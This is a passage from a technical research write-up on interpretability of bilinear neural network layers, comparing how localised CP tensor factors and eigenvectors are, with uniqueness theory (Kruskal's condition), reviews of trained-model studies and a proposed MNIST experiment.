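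The arithmetic grows in the same proportion, because each weight takes part in about one multiplication for every word or word fragment the layer processes. If training time were proportional to arithmetic, the full tensor at width 512 would have to reach the target loss in about one twenty-first as many steps as the bilinear layer to match its total time. The real factor is probably somewhat lower than 21, because GPUs handle large matrix multiplications efficiently, but such a large saving in steps still seems unlikely. The full tensor could still be faster if the factored layer gets stuck and never reaches the target.

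The full tensor is more likely to train faster when the layer is small. In the MNIST example with 32 images per batch, both forms took the same time per step, so the total time would depend only on the number of steps. The full tensor could need fewer steps than the CP factors because its loss is convex. When the loss is the squared error and there are only a few thousand weights, as in the full quadratic probes of Lee and Kondor, ordinary regression finds the best weights directly, without gradient steps.

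Between these extremes, the comparison is possible but takes a lot of compute. Six full tensors of width 512 would have about 403 million weights and need about 6.5 GB for the weights, gradients and running averages, which fits on one modern GPU. The whole model would do roughly 14 times as much arithmetic as the bilinear version, which has only 30 million parameters and takes little compute to train. Such a test should tune the learning rate separately for each version and record the loss against both steps and time, since the full tensor could well need fewer steps but more total time to reach the same loss.

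## Why might CP factors be more localised than eigenvectors?

The output x₁x₂, the product of two pixels, has a single CP component whose input factors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each use one pixel. The output's eigenvectors, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, each use both pixels. For other outputs, the eigenvectors can be as localised as the CP factors, or more so.

### Measuring the spread of a vector

The participation ratio of a vector v is

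PR(v) = (Σvᵢ²)² / Σvᵢ⁴

If v has k entries of equal size and zeros elsewhere, the ratio is k, so it is 1 for the factors of x₁x₂ and 2 for the eigenvectors. The ratio doesn't depend on the norm of v or the signs of its entries. A vector of 784 random numbers from a normal distribution has a ratio of about 784/3 = 261, so a factor that training has hardly changed should have a ratio near 261.

The ratio also does not depend on where the pixels are, so ten neighbouring pixels and ten scattered ones both give 10. Checking whether a factor is concentrated in one region of an image requires a second measure, such as the average squared distance of the weight from its centre.

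### The eigenvectors of one component

For a component with input factors b and c and output weight 1, the symmetrised interaction matrix is S = ½(bcᵀ + cbᵀ). If b and c aren't parallel, S has two nonzero eigenvalues,

λ = ½(bᵀc ± ‖b‖‖c‖)

with eigenvectors along b/‖b‖ ± c/‖c‖. *On yielding and jointly yielding entries of Euclidean distance matrices* (2016) proves the formula for the matrix without the factor ½. To check the plus sign, multiply S by b/‖b‖ + c/‖c‖. The part bcᵀ gives b/‖b‖ times (bᵀc + ‖b‖‖c‖), the part cbᵀ gives c/‖c‖ times the same number, and half the sum is λ times the original vector.

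One eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, because |bᵀc| < ‖b‖‖c‖ when b and c aren't parallel. If they are parallel, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, and its eigenvector is parallel to both factors.

Each eigenvector contains both factors in equal proportion, whatever their lengths. If b covers a patch in the top left corner of an image and c covers a patch in the bottom right, both eigenvectors cover both patches. If each patch has m equal weights, the factors have a participation ratio of m and the eigenvectors have a participation ratio of 2m.

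If the factors don't overlap and have participation ratios p and q, both eigenvectors have a participation ratio of 4pq/(p + q). For p = 1 and q = 100 this is about 4, compared with an average of 50.5 for the factors, even though each eigenvector covers every pixel that either factor uses. The value is low because half of each eigenvector's squared weight is on a single pixel, and the remaining pixels are so faint that they have little effect on the ratio. Average participation ratios can therefore favour the eigenvectors even when the factors give the simpler picture.

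### Overlapping components

With several components, the eigenvectors can also mix factors from different components. Two patterns of positive weights have a positive dot product if they overlap, so they cannot both be eigenvectors of the same matrix with different eigenvalues. CP factors do not have to be perpendicular, so they can overlap.

Consider a row of 28 pixels and the output

y = (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₂ + x₃)² + … + (x₂₇ + x₂₈)²

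This is a symmetric CP decomposition with 27 components. Each factor covers two neighbouring pixels and shares one of them with the next factor. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are waves that run along the whole row. Entry j of wave k is proportional to (−1)ʲcos(πk(j − ½)/28), for k from 1 to 27. The factors have a participation ratio of 2, compared with 18.7 for every wave except k = 14, which has a ratio of 28.

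Eigenvectors can still be localised if the patterns in the weights barely overlap or if positive and negative parts cancel. Pearce and colleagues describe the leading eigenvectors of a network trained on pictures of clothing as localised edge detectors.

### When the eigenvectors are more localised

The output y = x₁² − x₂² reverses the first example, because its eigenvectors are more localised than its CP factors. Its interaction matrix is diagonal, so its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output can be written as a single CP component, (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂), but each factor uses both pixels. No other single component works, because a quadratic polynomial splits into linear factors in only one way, apart from scaling and order.

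The table compares four outputs. Vectors are shown without scaling to length one, which doesn't affect the ratios.

| Output | CP factors | Ratios | Eigenvectors | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2, 2 |
| x₁² − x₂² | (1, −1), (1, 1) | 2, 2 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)(x₂ + x₃) | (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) | 2, 2 | (1, 2, 1), (1, 0, −1) | 2, 2 |
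| (x₁ + … + xₙ)² | (1, …, 1) twice | n, n | (1, …, 1) | n |

In the last row, the factors and the eigenvector are the same vector, spread over every input. An output that depends on the total brightness of an image cannot be described by a single localised component.

A low rank can even make the factors less localised. With two components, a CP layer could compute x₁² − x₂² from x₁·x₁ and x₂·x₂, whose factors use one pixel each. With one component, it has to use (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), whose factors both use two pixels. A layer with one component for each of the 307,720 products of two MNIST pixels could represent any quadratic function with single-pixel factors. Lowering the limit on R removes many of these localised solutions.

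### What favours localised factors

The CP form permits localised factors but doesn't favour them. In the row of 28 pixels, the eigenvectors and the localised factors each form a CP decomposition with 27 components, so a rank limit either allows both or excludes both.

Ordinary weight decay doesn't necessarily distinguish between such solutions either. For any α and β with α² + β² = 1,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = (αx₁ + βx₃)(αx₂ + βx₄) + (αx₃ − βx₁)(αx₄ − βx₂)

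Each factor uses one input at α = 1 and two at α = β = 1/√2. All the factors have length one for every α and β, so weight decay penalises them all equally.

A sparsity penalty does distinguish between them, because the sum of absolute values in each factor, |α| + |β|, is 1 for the localised factors and rises to 1.41 for the most spread ones. More generally, a vector of length one with k equal entries has an absolute sum of √k, so the penalty favours factors that use fewer inputs, as long as the layer can still compute the same function.

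Requiring all weights to be non-negative has a similar effect here. A mixed factor would produce unwanted products such as x₁x₄, and without negative weights no other component could cancel them, so only x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ can be components. But non-negative weights don't guarantee localised factors, since the factors of (x₁ + … + xₙ)² have no negative weights and still use every input.

Local connections are the most direct way to make factors localised. If the architecture allows each factor to use only one patch of 5 × 5 pixels, its participation ratio can't exceed 25. This is little evidence about whether a CP model would learn localised factors without that restriction.

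The training images also affect how localised the factors are. The gradient for b is a multiple of the input x, so plain gradient descent only adds multiples of training images to the factor. The sum is localised only if these multiples largely cancel outside some region. If a pixel is black in every image, its weight gets no gradient and keeps its random initial value unless weight decay removes it. These leftover weights can make a factor look more spread out than the part of it that affects the output.

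### One output does not determine its factors

Before interpreting a set of factors, one should know whether the same function has others. With a single output, it usually does. For every number t,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = (x₁ + tx₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − tx₂)

because the two extra products tx₂x₃ cancel. At t = 1, two of the four factors have a participation ratio of 2. At t = 100, all four ratios are very close to 1 again, but the two components are now almost exactly 100x₂x₃ and −100x₂x₃. A researcher would see localised factors and conclude that the layer relies on a product that doesn't occur in its output at all.

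The interaction tensor of a single output is a matrix, and as Borsoi and colleagues explain, matrix factorisations aren't unique. If Q = BCᵀ, then Q also equals (BM)(M⁻¹Cᵀ) for any invertible matrix M. Eigenvectors have the advantage of being unique up to sign and length if the eigenvalues are distinct.

A second output can remove this freedom. Let the layer also compute y₂ = x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ from the same two components. The new output adds the first component and subtracts the second, so at any other t it would be

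(x₁ + tx₃)x₂ − x₃(x₄ − tx₂) = x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ + 2tx₂x₃

The extra products now add up instead of cancelling, and only t = 0 gives the right result.

This rules out every other pair of components, including those given by other values of t. Since y₁ and y₂ aren't multiples of each other, any two components that produce both outputs must be combinations of y₁ and y₂, so they have the form ux₁x₂ + vx₃x₄. If u and v are both nonzero, this expression has four nonzero eigenvalues, but a single component has at most two. One component must therefore be a multiple of x₁x₂ and the other a multiple of x₃x₄, and each of these products splits into factors in only one way.

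The second output helps constrain t because it weights the components in different proportions. An output such as 2x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄ would not constrain t any further.

### Kruskal's condition

Joseph Kruskal found a general condition under which a CP decomposition is unique. The condition uses the Kruskal rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest number k such that every choice of k vectors from the set is linearly independent. Ordinary rank only requires that some choice of k vectors is independent. The vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have rank two but Kruskal rank one, because two of them are the same.

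Write k(A), k(B) and k(C) for the Kruskal ranks of the output factors and the two sets of input factors. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, give a new geometric proof that if

k(A) + k(B) + k(C) ≥ 2R + 2

then R is the CP rank of the tensor and no other decomposition with R components exists, apart from changes in order and scaling. Neither of these changes affects a participation ratio.

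In the example with two outputs, all three Kruskal ranks are 2, and their sum of 6 just meets the condition for R = 2. With only one output, k(A) is 1. Since k(B) and k(C) can't exceed R, the sum is at most 2R + 1, so a single output with two or more components never meets the condition.

An MNIST layer with ten outputs and R = 64 should meet Kruskal's condition. Random factors almost surely have Kruskal ranks of 10, 64 and 64, which add up to 138, while the condition requires 130. Training could still produce factors that fail, so the trained weights need checking. If both sets of input factors are linearly independent, their Kruskal ranks are 64 each, and the condition holds as long as no two output factors are proportional.

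In this case one can even calculate the factors from two interaction matrices. For output directions u and w, these are Qᵤ = BDᵤCᵀ and Q_w = BD_wCᵀ, where the matrices D are diagonal. For almost any choice of u and w,

QᵤQ_w⁺ = B(DᵤD_w⁻¹)B⁺

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that have none. The columns of B are eigenvectors of this product. The product isn't symmetric in general, so its eigenvectors don't have to be perpendicular. CP factors can thus be eigenvectors too, but they come from comparing two outputs rather than from analysing one.

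Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz also prove that a tensor meeting Kruskal's condition can't be approximated arbitrarily well with fewer than R components. This rules out the diverging components in de Silva and Lim's example. A layer with too few components could still diverge as its error approaches a value above zero.

*A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes that Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) replaces the condition on Kruskal ranks with one on ordinary ranks that can prove uniqueness in further cases. However, simply substituting ordinary ranks into Kruskal's inequality does not guarantee uniqueness. Suppose a layer computes y₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and y₂ = x₅x₆. The ordinary ranks are 2, 3 and 3, and their sum of 8 would meet the condition for R = 3, even though y₁ can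 still use any value of t. The Kruskal rank of the output factors is only 1, because the first two components feed the same output, so the correct sum is 7, which is too small.

Zhou, Iacovides and colleagues (2025) give an example of CP factors that are not unique in *Understanding the Rank of Tensor Networks via an Intuitive Example-Driven Approach*. They fitted three CP components to a frequency, time and channel array made from three signals of 20, 40 and 41 Hz. The 20 Hz signal appeared in all three frequency factors, and every run gave different factors. The signals were constant, so all components had practically the same time factor, which has the same effect as having only one output. When they added time samples that made the time factors independent, each component contained a single frequency. They analysed data rather than trained weights, but the mathematics is the same.

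### When only the symmetric part matters

Kruskal's condition can guarantee that a layer's tensor has a unique decomposition, but training can at best determine the function the layer computes, which doesn't depend on the tensor's antisymmetric parts. Another layer with a different tensor can therefore compute the same outputs with quite different factors.

Two layers can compute the same outputs even though one has more localised CP factors. For example, one layer computes y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁x₃. Its first component has input factors b = (1, 0, 0) and c = (0, 1, 0), and its second has b = (0, 0, 1) and c = (1, 0, 0). All Kruskal ranks are 2, so its tensor has a unique decomposition. But a second layer with components x₁(x₂ + x₃) and x₁(x₂ − x₃) produces the same outputs, since half their sum is y₁ and half their difference is y₂. The second layer has a different tensor, and two of its four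 input factors have a participation ratio of 2 instead of 1.

The condition failed to detect the alternative because it treats the two input modes as separate. The shared pixel x₁ is in the first mode of one component and the second mode of the other. Swapping b and c in the second component leaves the function unchanged but lowers k(B) to 1, so the condition no longer holds.

A safer approach is to symmetrise the tensor first. Each component then becomes the outer product of an output factor and the matrix ½(bcᵀ + cbᵀ), which has rank two if b and c aren't parallel. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, study sums of such terms, with matrices of any chosen rank. They don't discuss neural networks, but one of the theorems they review applies directly. For a bilinear layer it requires that

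- no two output factors are proportional, and
- all 2R input factors, from both sets together, are linearly independent.

The symmetrised terms are then unique. Each term splits into a product of two dot products in only one way, so the factors are unique too. The layer that shares x₁ fails the second requirement, as expected.

For MNIST pixels, the second requirement limits R to 784/2 = 392. With R = 64, one can put the 128 input factors into a matrix and check that its rank is 128. The matrix's smallest singular value also shows how close the factors are to being linearly dependent. If it is tiny, very different factors may compute almost the same function.

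The small transformers of Pearce and colleagues, with 2,048 components and vectors of length 512, are well outside this range. Borsoi and colleagues cite a much stronger result for typical tensors, which implies that almost all 512 × 512 × 512 tensors with 2,048 components have a unique decomposition. This result is also about the tensor, so it doesn't settle whether the function determines the factors.

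### Identifiability of polynomial networks

A network is identifiable if its function determines its weights, apart from changes such as reordering or rescaling the hidden units. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, analyse networks whose hidden units raise a dot product to a fixed power. When that power is two, a network with one hidden layer has exactly the symmetric CP form, so it has no antisymmetric parts.

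For squares, their sufficient condition is

k(A) + 2k(B) ≥ 2R + 2

which is Kruskal's condition with the two sets of input factors made equal. For almost all weights, it holds whenever the layer has at least two outputs, at least two hidden units and no more hidden units than inputs. With 784 pixels and ten outputs, it holds up to R = 788. With one output it never holds for squares, and the units would need to compute at least cubes. The reason is easy to see from x₁² + x₂², which also equals ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)².

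The result doesn't carry over to ordinary bilinear layers. One could rewrite each product as a difference of two squares, but the output factors of these squares would be a and −a, which are proportional. The squares are in fact not unique. For any nonzero s,

x₁x₂ = ¼(sx₁ + x₂/s)² − ¼(sx₁ − x₂/s)²

The product itself still has only one pair of factors. In this respect the ordinary form is easier to interpret than the symmetric one.

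Usevich and colleagues also prove that adding a single hidden unit to any of these networks creates infinitely many ways to compute the same function. The same happens in a bilinear layer that has more components than it needs. For example, a layer with two components could compute x₁x₂ as x₁(x₂ + x₃) − x₁x₃, or use any other pixel in place of x₃. R is usually guessed generously, so trained models can have surplus components. Even if these aren't exactly redundant, the loss may hardly depend on how they are arranged. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether separate training runs find the same factors.

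In deeper networks of this type, it is enough to check each pair of successive layers, with the pair's number of inputs reduced to the smallest width so far. If every pair passes, for almost all weights only finitely many different networks compute the same function. Networks with squaring activations whose layers never get wider pass this check if they have at least two outputs.

The exceptions can affect localisation. Usevich and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One version squares x₁ and x₂ in its first layer, so each factor there uses one input. Another version squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its second layer combines the results into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂. It then squares these and outputs the first square and the difference between the two squares. Both versions compute the same function, and in both, each pair of layers is unique by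 itself.

### Localised in which coordinates?

Whether a vector is localised depends on what its entries represent. In the MNIST networks of Pearce and colleagues, the embedding matrix E turns the image p into a vector x = Ep, whose entries can each depend on every pixel. A factor b with a single nonzero entry may therefore cover the whole image.

The remedy is to project the factor back to the pixels. Since bᵀEp = (Eᵀb)ᵀp, the pixel version of b is Eᵀb, and one should compute the participation ratio of that vector. For example, suppose the embedding computes x₁ = (p₁ + p₂)/√2 and x₂ = (p₁ − p₂)/√2, and the layer outputs 2x₁x₂. In terms of x, the factors have a participation ratio of 1 and the eigenvectors have a ratio of 2. In terms of pixels, the output is p₁² − p₂², so the factors have a ratio of 2 and the eigenvectors have a ratio of 1.

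CP factors are the same whether one projects the layer's factors onto the pixels or first rewrites the whole tensor in terms of pixels, because each component remains a single component. The order matters for eigenvectors. For example, if the output is x₁x₂ and the embedding is x₁ = p₁ and x₂ = p₁ + p₂, projecting the layer's eigenvectors gives (2, 1) and (0, −1), which aren't perpendicular and have participation ratios of 1.47 and 1. Rewriting the output as p₁² + p₁p₂ and then computing eigenvectors gives two perpendicular vectors, each with a ratio of 1.33. The two procedures agree if the rows of E are perpendicular and have length one, but training doesn't ensure this.

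Pearce and colleagues project the eigenvectors after computing them, so the images they show need not be perpendicular to each other. Testing whether perpendicularity itself spreads the patterns over the image requires computing the eigenvectors in pixel space, where the images are perpendicular. A comparison with CP factors should therefore state which procedure it uses.

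## Are the factors of trained models more localised?

The eigenvectors of trained image classifiers are often fairly localised, so CP factors would have to be more localised than that to have an advantage. There is much less evidence about the factors. The main studies of bilinear image models show eigenvectors, or other vectors calculated from the trained weights, rather than the factors the network learned.

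### Eigenvectors of digits and clothes

In Pearce and colleagues' MNIST networks, the leading positive eigenvector for a digit shows either a stroke typical of that digit or a rough image of the whole digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the top horizontal stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. Negative eigenvectors tend to cover strokes that would turn the digit into another one. For example, the first negative eigenvector for 4 covers the pixels that would make it a 9.

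Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, gives more localised eigenvectors. They respond to the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers or, in *Weight-based Decomposition*, to the neck and sleeves of a shirt. These eigenvectors have positive weights on one side of an edge and negative weights on the other, so they respond when the image is bright on only one side.

How localised the eigenvectors look depends partly on which ones a researcher selects. *Weight-based Decomposition* describes the eigenvectors for the digits 0, 2, 3 and 6 as resembling the full digit, and those for 4 and 5 as emphasising parts of it. The paper ranks eigenvectors by their average contribution to the output, which favours those that resemble complete digits because they overlap more with the images. Ranking by eigenvalue could put smaller patterns first, though the two rankings often agree on the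 top one or two.

The eigenvectors also depend on the output direction, so a layer has no single set of them to compare with its factors. Pearce and colleagues calculated the output directions that account for most of the interaction tensor. The most important one separates digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal line, mainly 5. The second separates similar lines, but mostly in the top half of the image.

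A single eigenvector can also contain two patterns. The second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 has a 1 slanted one way in its positive weights and a 1 slanted another way in its negative weights. Either slant raises the score because the eigenvector's dot product with the input is squared. The participation ratio counts the pixels of both patterns.

### What input noise does to the patterns

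Pearce and colleagues trained networks on images with different amounts of added noise. The eigenvectors looked more like digits as the noise grew. For scale, an average digit had a norm of about 0.3, and noise with a norm of 1 left the digits heavily distorted but recognisable.

They also measured how many pixels the leading eigenvectors effectively used. The measure was the squared sum of absolute weights divided by the sum of squared weights, the same ratio they had applied to eigenvalues. Noise had a large effect on this ratio, and they conclude that noise makes the eigenvectors sparser.

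A low effective pixel count alone does not show that an eigenvector is concentrated in one region, because eigenvectors can become sparser while looking more like whole digits. A typical MNIST digit covers roughly 150 of the 784 pixels, whereas a random vector has an effective pixel count of about 499 by this ratio. Removing scattered weights and leaving a digit therefore lowers the count, but the digit still extends across the middle of the image.

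The effective pixel count also gives more weight to faint pixels than the participation ratio does. An eigenvector that combines a single pixel with an even patch of 100 others has a participation ratio of about 4 but an effective pixel count of about 60. Studies that use different measures could therefore reach different conclusions about how localised the same vector is.

Training with noise probably removes scattered weights because the noise makes them harmful. If every pixel has independent noise of variance σ², the dot product vᵀx gains noise of variance σ²‖v‖². Weight on a pixel that is almost always black adds to this noise without adding information, so removing it should lower the training loss. The same argument applies to the CP factors b and c. Comparing factors from a network trained with noise to eigenvectors from one trained without it would mostly measure the effect of the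 noise.

The kind of noise also matters. In experiments by Pearce and colleagues, independent Gaussian noise worked best. Turning random pixels black or white reduced both accuracy and interpretability. Perlin noise, which consists of smooth patches, did worst and left the overfitted pixels in place. It may have failed to remove them because smooth noise largely cancels out in a vector whose neighbouring weights have opposite signs.

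Regularisation can make the patterns cleaner without lowering accuracy. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, adding noise before every layer removed the large weights at the edge of the image and raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well made the patterns cleaner still but returned accuracy to its level without regularisation.

Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels also produced several eigenvectors with similar patterns at different places, and made the patterns smoother and wider. How localised an eigenvector is therefore depends on how the images vary as well as on the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular.

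### A layer's own factors

All these eigenvectors come from bilinear layers, whose weights are already in CP form, so the images don't show what a network looks like without a CP constraint. The eigenvectors are one description of a CP layer's weights, and the layer's own factors (the rows of its two input projections) are another.

A fair test would compare the factors with the eigenvectors of the same trained layer. Pearce and colleagues show only the eigenvectors, but they have published their code, so anyone who trains one of their small MNIST networks can calculate both from the same weights.

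Comparing the input factors with the eigenvectors needs some care, because the two sets differ in size and purpose. The networks in *Weight-based Decomposition* have an embedding of width 300 and 300 hidden units, which gives 600 input factors shared by all ten digits and 3,000 eigenvectors, 300 for each digit. Most of the eigenvectors hardly matter, and some of the factors may not matter either.

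The layer might also compute the same function with other factors, which could be more or less localised. The uniqueness theorem that Domanov and De Lathauwer review doesn't rule this out, because in a space of 300 dimensions it covers at most 150 components, and this layer has 300.

The leading eigenvectors are fairly stable by comparison. Pearce and colleagues found that the top eigenvectors from different training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the best matches between networks of width 300 and width 30 had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6, although the patterns could still look alike.

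A language model better illustrates what factors could add. Pearce and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of one of its bilinear layers with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that express activations as sums of a few recurring directions. One output feature makes positive words such as "good" more likely when a negation such as "not" appears where a negative word would otherwise be expected. Input features for negation interact strongly with input features for negative words, but neither kind interacts much with itself, so the layer has learned something close to the product x₁x₂.

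The interaction matrix for this output has two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Both eigenvectors, v and w, mix negation with sentiment. By the difference of squares, their two terms combine into a single CP component with the factors

√0.62 v + √0.66 w and √0.62 v − √0.66 w

A sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, so it must lie close to the direction of one of these factors. One factor should therefore mainly represent sentiment and the other negation. This would be clearer, but Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the circuit. A component calculated from two eigenvectors is also not necessarily one of the 2,048 that the layer learned.

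### Atoms in χ-nets

Dooms and colleagues trained a χ-net with three bilinear layers on photographs of house numbers, then rewrote it with their diagonalisation method. They call the rows of the resulting embedding matrix atoms. Some of the most important atoms look like localised edge detectors, and others look like rough digits.

These atoms aren't raw CP factors, even though each bilinear layer was trained in CP form. The method first makes the rows of the embedding perpendicular to each other and passes the remaining part of the matrix on to the next layer. It then rotates the rows towards the directions that matter most to the whole network. Rotation preserves right angles, so the atoms are perpendicular to each other, like eigenvectors. They are further evidence that perpendicular patterns can be localised, but they don't show that a CP constraint localises anything.

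The first two layers of this network are almost linear, because about 90% of the norm of their interaction matrices comes from interactions with the constant input. These layers mainly add atoms together, so Dooms and colleagues could trace the eigenvectors of the last layer back to the pixels through the linear parts. The first positive eigenvector for a digit often shows a typical example of the digit, and the second often shows its most noticeable stroke. Again, the most important patterns are not always the most localised.

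Projecting the rows of the first bilinear layer's two input matrices back to the pixels, before diagonalising the network, would show the CP factors. Comparing those images with the atoms would show how much of the atoms' appearance comes from the diagonalisation.

### Convolutional agents

Localised patterns are almost unavoidable in convolutional networks. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained agents with bilinear convolution layers to play simple video games. Each layer applies two filters to the same small patch and multiplies the results. The layer's eigenvectors, which they call eigenfilters, have one weight for each input channel at each position in the patch.

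Eigenfilters and the corresponding CP factors can't extend beyond their patch, whatever the agent learns. With a 3 × 3 patch and 16 channels, for example, an eigenfilter has only 144 weights. A small patch in a deep layer can still depend on a large part of the image, because earlier layers have combined neighbouring pixels.

Factors and eigenvectors are unusually easy to compare in these agents because their bilinear layers have no output projection. Each output channel is therefore a single CP component whose factors are its two filters. Oozeer and colleagues found exactly two nonzero eigenvalues per channel, which matches the formula for one component. Both eigenfilters must therefore mix the two filters equally.

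Oozeer and colleagues considered single channels uninformative and analysed combinations of channels. They trained a linear probe to detect a piece of cheese at a fixed position in a maze, and used the probe to choose an output direction for the layer before it. The leading positive eigenfilter for this direction responded most strongly at the cheese.

Their images show where in the maze the eigenfilters respond, not how the weights are spread within a filter. A filter that uses its entire patch can still respond at only one place. Plotting the two filters of a channel beside its eigenfilters would be more informative and wouldn't require training a new agent.

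### Sparse CP extractors

The most clearly localised results come from TensorNN, a model with an explicit sparsity penalty. *A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the model. It has a set of weight arrays called extractors, each of which reduces the input to one number. An ordinary ReLU network then makes a prediction from these numbers. Each extractor is a short CP decomposition with one factor per mode, so an extractor for colour photographs combines patterns over rows, columns and colours.

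The extractors are linear in the input, and their entries weight single pixels, not pairs of pixels. They aren't interaction tensors, so the results are evidence about how CP training behaves but not about how a bilinear layer represents interactions.

Chen and colleagues applied TensorNN to photographs of faces and to fluorescence measurements, which record how much light a sample emits at different wavelengths when lit with light of other wavelengths. The table lists the parts of the input with the most weight. The number of extractors is the median over repeated splits of the data.

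| Prediction | Samples | Size of each input | Extractors | Parts with the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much a person is smiling | 5,721 | 45 × 45 × 3 | 46 | Mouth, cheeks and area around the eyes |
| Whether the mouth is closed | 5,721 | 45 × 45 × 3 | 32 | Mouth |
| Ash content of sugar | 268 | 571 × 7 | 11.5 | A few excitation wavelengths, across many emission wavelengths |
| Hydroquinone content of a mixture | 26 | 69 × 24 | 10 | Three emission bands and two excitation bands |

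The maps behind this table sum squared weights over all extractors. Squared weights can't cancel, so if a map is confined to the mouth, the heavily weighted extractors are too. But a broad map could come from a few broad extractors or many localised ones. The maps also don't show single factors, because each extractor is a sum of components that can partly cancel.

A second set of experiments used synthetic data with a known correct region, such as a horse shape in a 32 × 32 array. The recovered maps largely matched the true regions. Chen and colleagues show the one run out of 50 with the lowest prediction error, so a typical map may be less accurate.

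The penalty groups all the weights that an extractor has for one row of the image, across all of its components, and pushes them towards zero together. It does the same for columns and colours. If all the weights for a row reach zero, the extractor doesn't use that row. The extractor then covers only the places where its remaining rows and columns cross. If those rows are adjacent, and so are the columns, these places form a rectangle, which suits a feature like a mouth in the middle of a portrait.

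Chen and colleagues say this penalty makes the extractors locally sparse. They report no run without it, so their results don't show how much of the localisation would remain. The penalty probably explains why many weights are small or zero. But it doesn't favour adjacent rows over scattered ones, so the connected shape of the mouth region must come mainly from the photographs.

The target also affects the size of the region. Both face tasks used the same photographs and the same kind of penalty, but the smile map was much broader. The penalty evidently doesn't confine every solution to a small area, although its strength was tuned separately for each task.

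Many of the extractors are nearly redundant. A stronger penalty reduced the median number of extractors from 46 to 9.5 for smiles and from 32 to 3.5 for closed mouths, while the prediction error rose by only 3.64% and 1.60% in relative terms. Different runs could therefore divide the same region among the extractors in different ways. Training the same model without only the penalty on rows and columns would isolate that penalty's effect.

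### When a CP fit mixes patterns

The example of the 20, 40 and 41 Hz signals shows that a plain CP fit can miss localised factors even when they exist. Zhou and colleagues also analyse an idealised version with three frequencies and three channels, in which each channel contains one constant signal. The time factors are all the same, so the fit only has to satisfy

FMᵀ = I

where the columns of F are the frequency factors, the columns of M are the channel factors and I is the identity matrix. Setting F = M = I gives factors with a participation ratio of 1. But every other invertible F also works, with M = (F⁻¹)ᵀ, and almost all of these solutions mix all three frequencies.

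Their fit to the more realistic signals produced such a mixture in both the channel and frequency factors. After the added time samples made the decomposition unique, each channel factor had a single nonzero entry.

A digit classifier's ten outputs should rule out many mixtures, but components with nearly proportional output factors can still mix. For example, if two separate interactions matter only for the digit 7, training may combine them differently in each run. Localised factors from a single run are therefore weak evidence that the function itself has localised parts.

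### A test that would decide the matter

A direct test is possible with small networks and standard data:

1. Train CP layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with R = 16, 32, 64 and 128. Let them read the pixels directly, without an embedding, so that every factor is an image.
2. Use ten random seeds for each setting, with and without input noise. Leave out sparsity penalties and local connections.
3. Train full symmetrised tensors on the same data, and adjust their regularisation until their validation accuracy matches that of the CP layers.
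4. Calculate the participation ratio of every input factor and eigenvector, and the average squared distance of its weight from its centre.
5. Match the factors from different seeds and record their cosine similarities.

Within one CP layer, both sets of vectors describe the same function, so their accuracy is the same. Testing whether training in CP form changes the eigenvectors themselves requires the full tensor. Matching accuracy matters for that test, because a network that has learned less could have noisier eigenvectors for that reason alone.

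The averages should weight each vector by its importance, which could be the product of the three factor lengths for a component and the absolute eigenvalue for an eigenvector. Otherwise, unused factors that have kept their random initial values would make the factors look spread out, and hundreds of negligible eigenvectors would make the eigenvectors look spread out too.

The experiment also needs a case with a known answer. Suppose each corner of an image contains one of two shapes. One output should be positive if the shapes in the top left and bottom right match, and a second should do the same for the other two corners. Two components can compute this, each with one factor per corner. The eigenvectors for each output must cover two corners, so their participation ratios should be about twice as high. If training doesn't find the localised factors even in this case, we could conclude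 little about the CP form from their absence on MNIST.

A harder case would be a dataset in which each MNIST digit occupies only one quadrant of the image. *Weight-based Decomposition* predicts that the eigenvectors would probably contain patterns for all four quadrants. CP factors might too, because when only one quadrant contains a digit, a component whose factors repeat the same strokes in every quadrant gives the same output as four localised components.

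The rank limit favours the repeated pattern because it uses one component instead of four. Weight decay also favours it, because the combined component is four times as large as a single localised one but has only 4^(2/3), or about 2.5, times the penalty, while four separate components have four times the penalty. Input noise favours localised factors, since a factor confined to one quadrant collects noise from fewer pixels. Training on this dataset would show whether a low rank can make factors less localised in practice.

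The optimiser may also affect how localised the factors are. With plain gradient descent and normally distributed initial weights, rotating all the images in pixel space would rotate the learned factors, so any preference for single pixels would have to come from the data. Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so it can favour some directions over others. Because Pearce and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, it would be worth repeating part of the experiment with plain gradient descent.

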